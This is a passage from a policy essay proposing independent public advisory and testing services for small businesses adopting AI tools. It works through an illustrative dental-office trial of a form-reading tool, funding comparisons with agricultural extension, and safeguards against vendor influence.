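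The most sensible arrangement is probably for NIST to write the methods, a few universities to run the tests every quarter, and outside evaluators to check a sample. NSF could pay for a pilot through the competitions it plans for its AI programme. A laboratory with ten staff might cost $2 million a year, about 3% of what NSF would spend on all its hubs and the national lead.

Even good tests would not restore extension's link from the field back to research. When soybean growers reported nematodes, the university could breed a resistant variety, but it cannot repair a vendor's AI product. Vendors can learn from usage data that customers abandoned a feature, but not that a clinic recorded the wrong allergy. Advisers could report failures to the test laboratories, which could then add the task that went wrong to the next round of tests. Where no vendor finds a use worth serving, a university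 could sometimes build a tool itself, as the Extension Foundation did with its chatbot.

### A trial at a dental practice

Suppose a dental practice receives 40 handwritten patient forms a week. The receptionist takes six minutes to type each one into the records system. A vendor offers a tool that reads scanned forms for $200 a month and advertises 98% accuracy.

Each form has 30 entries. If the tool gets each entry right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of getting a whole form right. The vendor's claim could be true and nearly half the forms would still contain a mistake.

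The owner and an adviser could test the tool in five steps:

1. They write down what would count as success before they see any results. The owner will buy the tool only if it lowers the total cost, including staff time, and makes no more mistakes about allergies and medicines than the receptionist does.
2. They make the test forms. Staff, friends and a few older relatives fill in 100 forms by hand for invented patients. No real patient's details go to the vendor, and the adviser knows the right answer for every entry.
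3. They measure the baseline. The receptionist types all 100 forms as usual while the adviser keeps time.
4. The tool reads the same forms, and a colleague checks its output against the paper, also against the clock.
5. Somebody who does not know who or what produced each record counts the wrong entries.

The results below are invented. Staff time costs $22 an hour, and the monthly cost includes the subscription.

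| | Receptionist types | Tool alone | Tool, then a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries out of 3,000 | 24 | 45 | 22 |
| Wrong allergies or medicines | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Staff minutes per form | 6 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Staff hours per week | 4 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Monthly cost | $381 | $232 | $486 |

With 45 mistakes in 3,000 entries, the tool is 98.5% accurate, which is as good as the vendor promised. Without checking, it would save the practice about $150 a month, and a salesman would stop there. But it got six allergies or medicines wrong, so somebody has to check the forms. With checking, the practice would pay $105 a month more than it does now for records that are no better, so the owner does not buy the tool.

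Checking only the allergies and medicines would take about a minute and a half per form and save three hours a week, but correcting mistakes in the other entries, such as insurance numbers, would use up that time. The tool made 16 more mistakes than the receptionist in those entries. That is about six extra mistakes a week, each taking half an hour to correct.

The trial is too small to show that the tool is less safe than the receptionist. If the two were equally reliable, the tool would still make at least six of seven serious mistakes about one time in sixteen. The owner can decide on cost alone, but a state that wanted to know about safety would need results from many practices.

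The practice should set a date to review its decision not to buy. The tool would be worth having at $90 a month, or if checking took two and a half minutes per form instead of four and a half. The practice can keep the 100 forms and repeat the test in an afternoon when a new version comes out. Other dentists could use the forms too, although their own may have a different layout.

The best advice may not involve AI. For example, if patients typed their answers on a phone before the visit, nobody would have to read their handwriting.

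### What it would cost

Congress gave extension $561.7 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is just under $300 for each of the country's roughly 1.9 million farms. Only about half of extension's work concerns agriculture, so about $150 per farm is a better estimate.

If NSF funds all 56 hubs, they will cost $56 million a year, and the national lead will add as much as $5 million. Klein (2026), in *NSF Wants an AI Hub in Every State*, counts 33 million small businesses, which puts spending at about $1.85 per business. Roughly four in five American small businesses have no employees, and counting only those that do raises the figure to about $9.

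State and county money widens the funding gap between extension and an AI hub. The Texas A&M AgriLife Extension Service gets $85 million from the state, $66 million from grants, contracts and fees, $41 million from counties and only $14 million from federal appropriations. The total comes to about $900 for each of the state's roughly 230,000 farms, though some of it pays for youth, health and wildlife work. A $1 million hub would have about 30 cents for each small business in Texas.

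The comparison is a little unfair to the hubs, because extension covers every part of farming and a hub covers only one subject. Small firms can also get general advice from their SBDC. But the gap is too large for adjustments like these to close.

The number of clients per adviser may be a more useful measure. If an adviser costs $125,000 a year with travel and overheads, a hub in Kansas could hire eight with its whole $1 million. Each would have about 34,000 of the state's 273,419 small businesses, compared with the 1,000 to 2,000 farmers per agent that the World Bank reports for most countries. The Texas Legislative Budget Board (2025) lists about 1,119 posts for the state's extension service, or one for every 200 farms, though many of those posts do not advise farmers.

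A trial like the dentist's might take ten hours of an adviser's time. An adviser who spends 1,000 hours a year with clients could run 100 trials, and eight advisers could run 800, at $1,250 per trial. At that rate, the eight would need more than 300 years to reach every small business in Kansas once, or almost 70 years to reach only those with employees.

Publishing test results would change these numbers more than hiring more advisers would. If a current table of results let an adviser answer an owner's question in half an hour, each adviser could answer 2,000 questions a year. Eight advisers could then answer 16,000, enough for more than a quarter of the Kansas firms with employees. They would run the ten-hour trials only for products that nobody had tested, and post the results for everybody else.

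The better of the World Bank's two ratios is one adviser per 1,000 clients. Matching it for every American small firm with employees would take about 6,600 advisers and $825 million a year. Congress is unlikely to pay that much for advice on one subject, so advisers would have to ration their time. If they help whoever calls first, they will mostly help confident owners, as extension agents once mostly helped larger farmers.

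### Why short grants are a poor fit

AI advice needs more than temporary funding. The health IT centres were funded temporarily, roughly on the reasoning that practices would soon know how to use the technology, and they closed just as many practices were about to need them again. That reasoning is even weaker for AI, because an adviser's answer may need to change with each new release of an AI tool.

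Extension's funding also gives it several overseers. NCHEMS (2026), a research centre on higher education, describes agents who answer to local councils, state governments and their universities, while USDA receives plans of work and yearly reports. A hub answers mainly to NSF. Local oversight can do harm, as it did to Black farmers in the South, but without any, nobody nearby could insist on a better adviser.

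A service with long-term funding can still update its content frequently. SeedAI reports that education programmes often revise their courses only every two to four years and risk teaching obsolete tools. It suggests short units that staff can replace one at a time. A service could employ permanent advisers and set its teaching materials to expire after six months.

### Should government do this at all?

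One objection is that government has no business promoting a commercial product. Taxpayers would be helping AI companies find customers, and officials could be wrong about what is good for a bakery. The hybrid corn campaign supports this worry, since according to Sutch the USDA urged farmers to switch before the seed was clearly profitable.

The case for publicly funding tests of AI tools is much stronger than the case for a campaign to promote them. A test of invoice-reading software is useful to every firm that handles invoices, but no single bakery would pay for it. Private firms can sell such tests, but a tester that charges readers has to withhold the results from everyone else, and one that charges vendors has a reason to please them. Installing a tool mostly benefits the firm that uses it, so there is a better case for charging the firm for help with installation. A service could offer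 free test results and a free first visit, then charge for longer work. The fee should be small, because several health IT centres found that charging put doctors off.

Another objection, which has become stronger over the past year, is that the market already provides advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) announced training for 40,000 small-business owners over three years, supported by a Google fund. In July, OpenAI's *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (2026) announced a scheme for entrepreneurs. In November the company began recruiting for *OpenWorks*, which pays local experts to give small firms free help with projects the owners choose.

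*OpenAI Launches OpenWorks, Paying Local AI Experts Up to $8,000 a Month* (Faisal, 2026) reports that partners commit to four full days of in-person work each month, and that the firms they help get three free months of ChatGPT Business. The top rate comes to $2,000 per in-person day, though it also covers other duties. The Kansas adviser in the example costs less than $600 per working day. OpenAI can therefore outbid a public service for skilled people, and a hub that tried to compete by offering the same help with ChatGPT would waste its money.

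But an OpenAI employee is unlikely to tell a florist that a competitor's product is better, and three free months encourage owners to pay for a fourth. The market offers much more help with using a product than with choosing one. A public service could concentrate on comparing products and advising owners when to buy nothing, then send them to the vendor's free help once they have decided. This would also be cheaper than advising on everything. Where independent consultants already give this advice well and cheaply, the service should refer clients to them too.

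The hardest objection to answer is that a service instructed to raise adoption cannot be neutral. NSF asks each hub to be a neutral convener, but one of the programme's goals is for small businesses to adopt AI, and NSF says the programme will "dismantle barriers that slow AI adoption". An owner's sound judgement that a tool is too expensive could look like one of those barriers. Advisers respond to what their funders measure, as the health IT centres did when the government paid them for adoption.

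The only good reply is to change the instruction. A service could aim to help owners make decisions they still think are right six months later, and count the dentist who bought nothing as a success. The visits that persuaded doctors to prescribe heavily advertised drugs less often show that public money can pay for this kind of advice. The opposite danger is that advisers might say no to everything to avoid blame for bad purchases, so the service should also later ask clients who declined a tool whether they regret it.

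### Rules for a service

The Small Business Development Centers, which NSF expects its hubs to work with, already have a vendor partner. On 30 September 2026, their association, America's SBDC (2026), announced a partnership with OpenAI to train small businesses in AI. OpenAI's *Helping small businesses put AI to work* describes the partnership as a way to train advisers and reach local firms. According to Mchunu's *America's SBDC and OpenAI Bet on Local Advisors* (2026), the first phase will train about 150 advisers and reach at least 1,000 firms through workshops, and owners who complete it will get free access to ChatGPT Plus.

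Individual centres were working with OpenAI before that. OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT for small businesses* advertised an August workshop in San Jose, presented with the local SBDC and the California governor's business office. FIU Business' *FIU helps power OpenAI Academy's effort to bring AI skills* describes Florida SBDC consultants working alongside OpenAI mentors at the Miami session of the Small Business AI Jam, for which over 200 local businesses had registered.

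The centres have understandable reasons to accept, since their counsellors need training, OpenAI knows its product, and Congress has not funded another source of training. NSF's call sets no rule on independence from vendors, so a service would have to adopt its own.

Advisers should not accept anything from AI vendors, including travel, speaking fees and personal subscriptions. Even a free subscription can influence their advice, because advisers tend to recommend the product they know best. They can, however, use free versions open to everybody. When the service tests a product, it should buy an ordinary subscription without identifying itself, so that it gets the same product a shop would get.

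**Vendor funding.** Vendors should pay into a common fund that the service controls, and should have no right to choose the towns, lessons or tests. Reasonable limits might be a tenth of the budget from any one vendor and a quarter from all of them together, so that the service could survive if they withdrew. Vendors should get two weeks to point out factual errors in a test result, but no power to stop publication. Nebraska's tractor tests show that industry can pay fees without controlling the results. The SBDC workshops would fit these rules if the same course also taught a competitor's product and covered reasons to buy neither. Free ChatGPT Plus would not fit, but a voucher that the owner could spend on any vendor's product would.

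**Disclosure.** At the first meeting, an adviser should tell the client who funds the service and which companies have trained the adviser. Every quarter, the service should publish how often its advisers recommended each product and how often they recommended none. If 75% of recommendations went to the company that trained the advisers, outsiders could ask why. The service should publish clients' results only in aggregate and never give their records to vendors.

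**Randomised roll-out.** A new service cannot help everybody at once, so it can choose at random who goes first. This costs little and is fairer than favouring whoever hears about it earliest. The SBDC network could train a random half of its 150 advisers now and the rest six months later. If the trained half then recommended ChatGPT much more often than the untrained half did for similar clients, the network would know that the training had affected their advice, though it would still have to judge whether the advice had got better or worse.

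The same method could show whether advice helps firms. Suppose 1,600 Kansas firms apply for 800 places, and the hub chooses by lottery and asks the rest to wait a year. It then asks both groups about profits, hours worked and what they spend on software they no longer use. If nearly all the firms replied, researchers could reliably detect an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations. The AI mentor in Kenya harmed weaker owners by about 0.09 standard deviations, so a lottery in one state could miss a similar effect. Ten states that ran the same lottery and asked the same questions could together detect an effect of about 0.06 among the weaker half of their firms.

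Comparing states with and without hubs would be a poor substitute for drawing lots, because NSF picks the early states on the strength of their proposals, and those states may already be better organised. Each hub should publish its questions before drawing lots and publish all its results afterwards, since a hub seeking its next grant will be tempted to release only the favourable ones.
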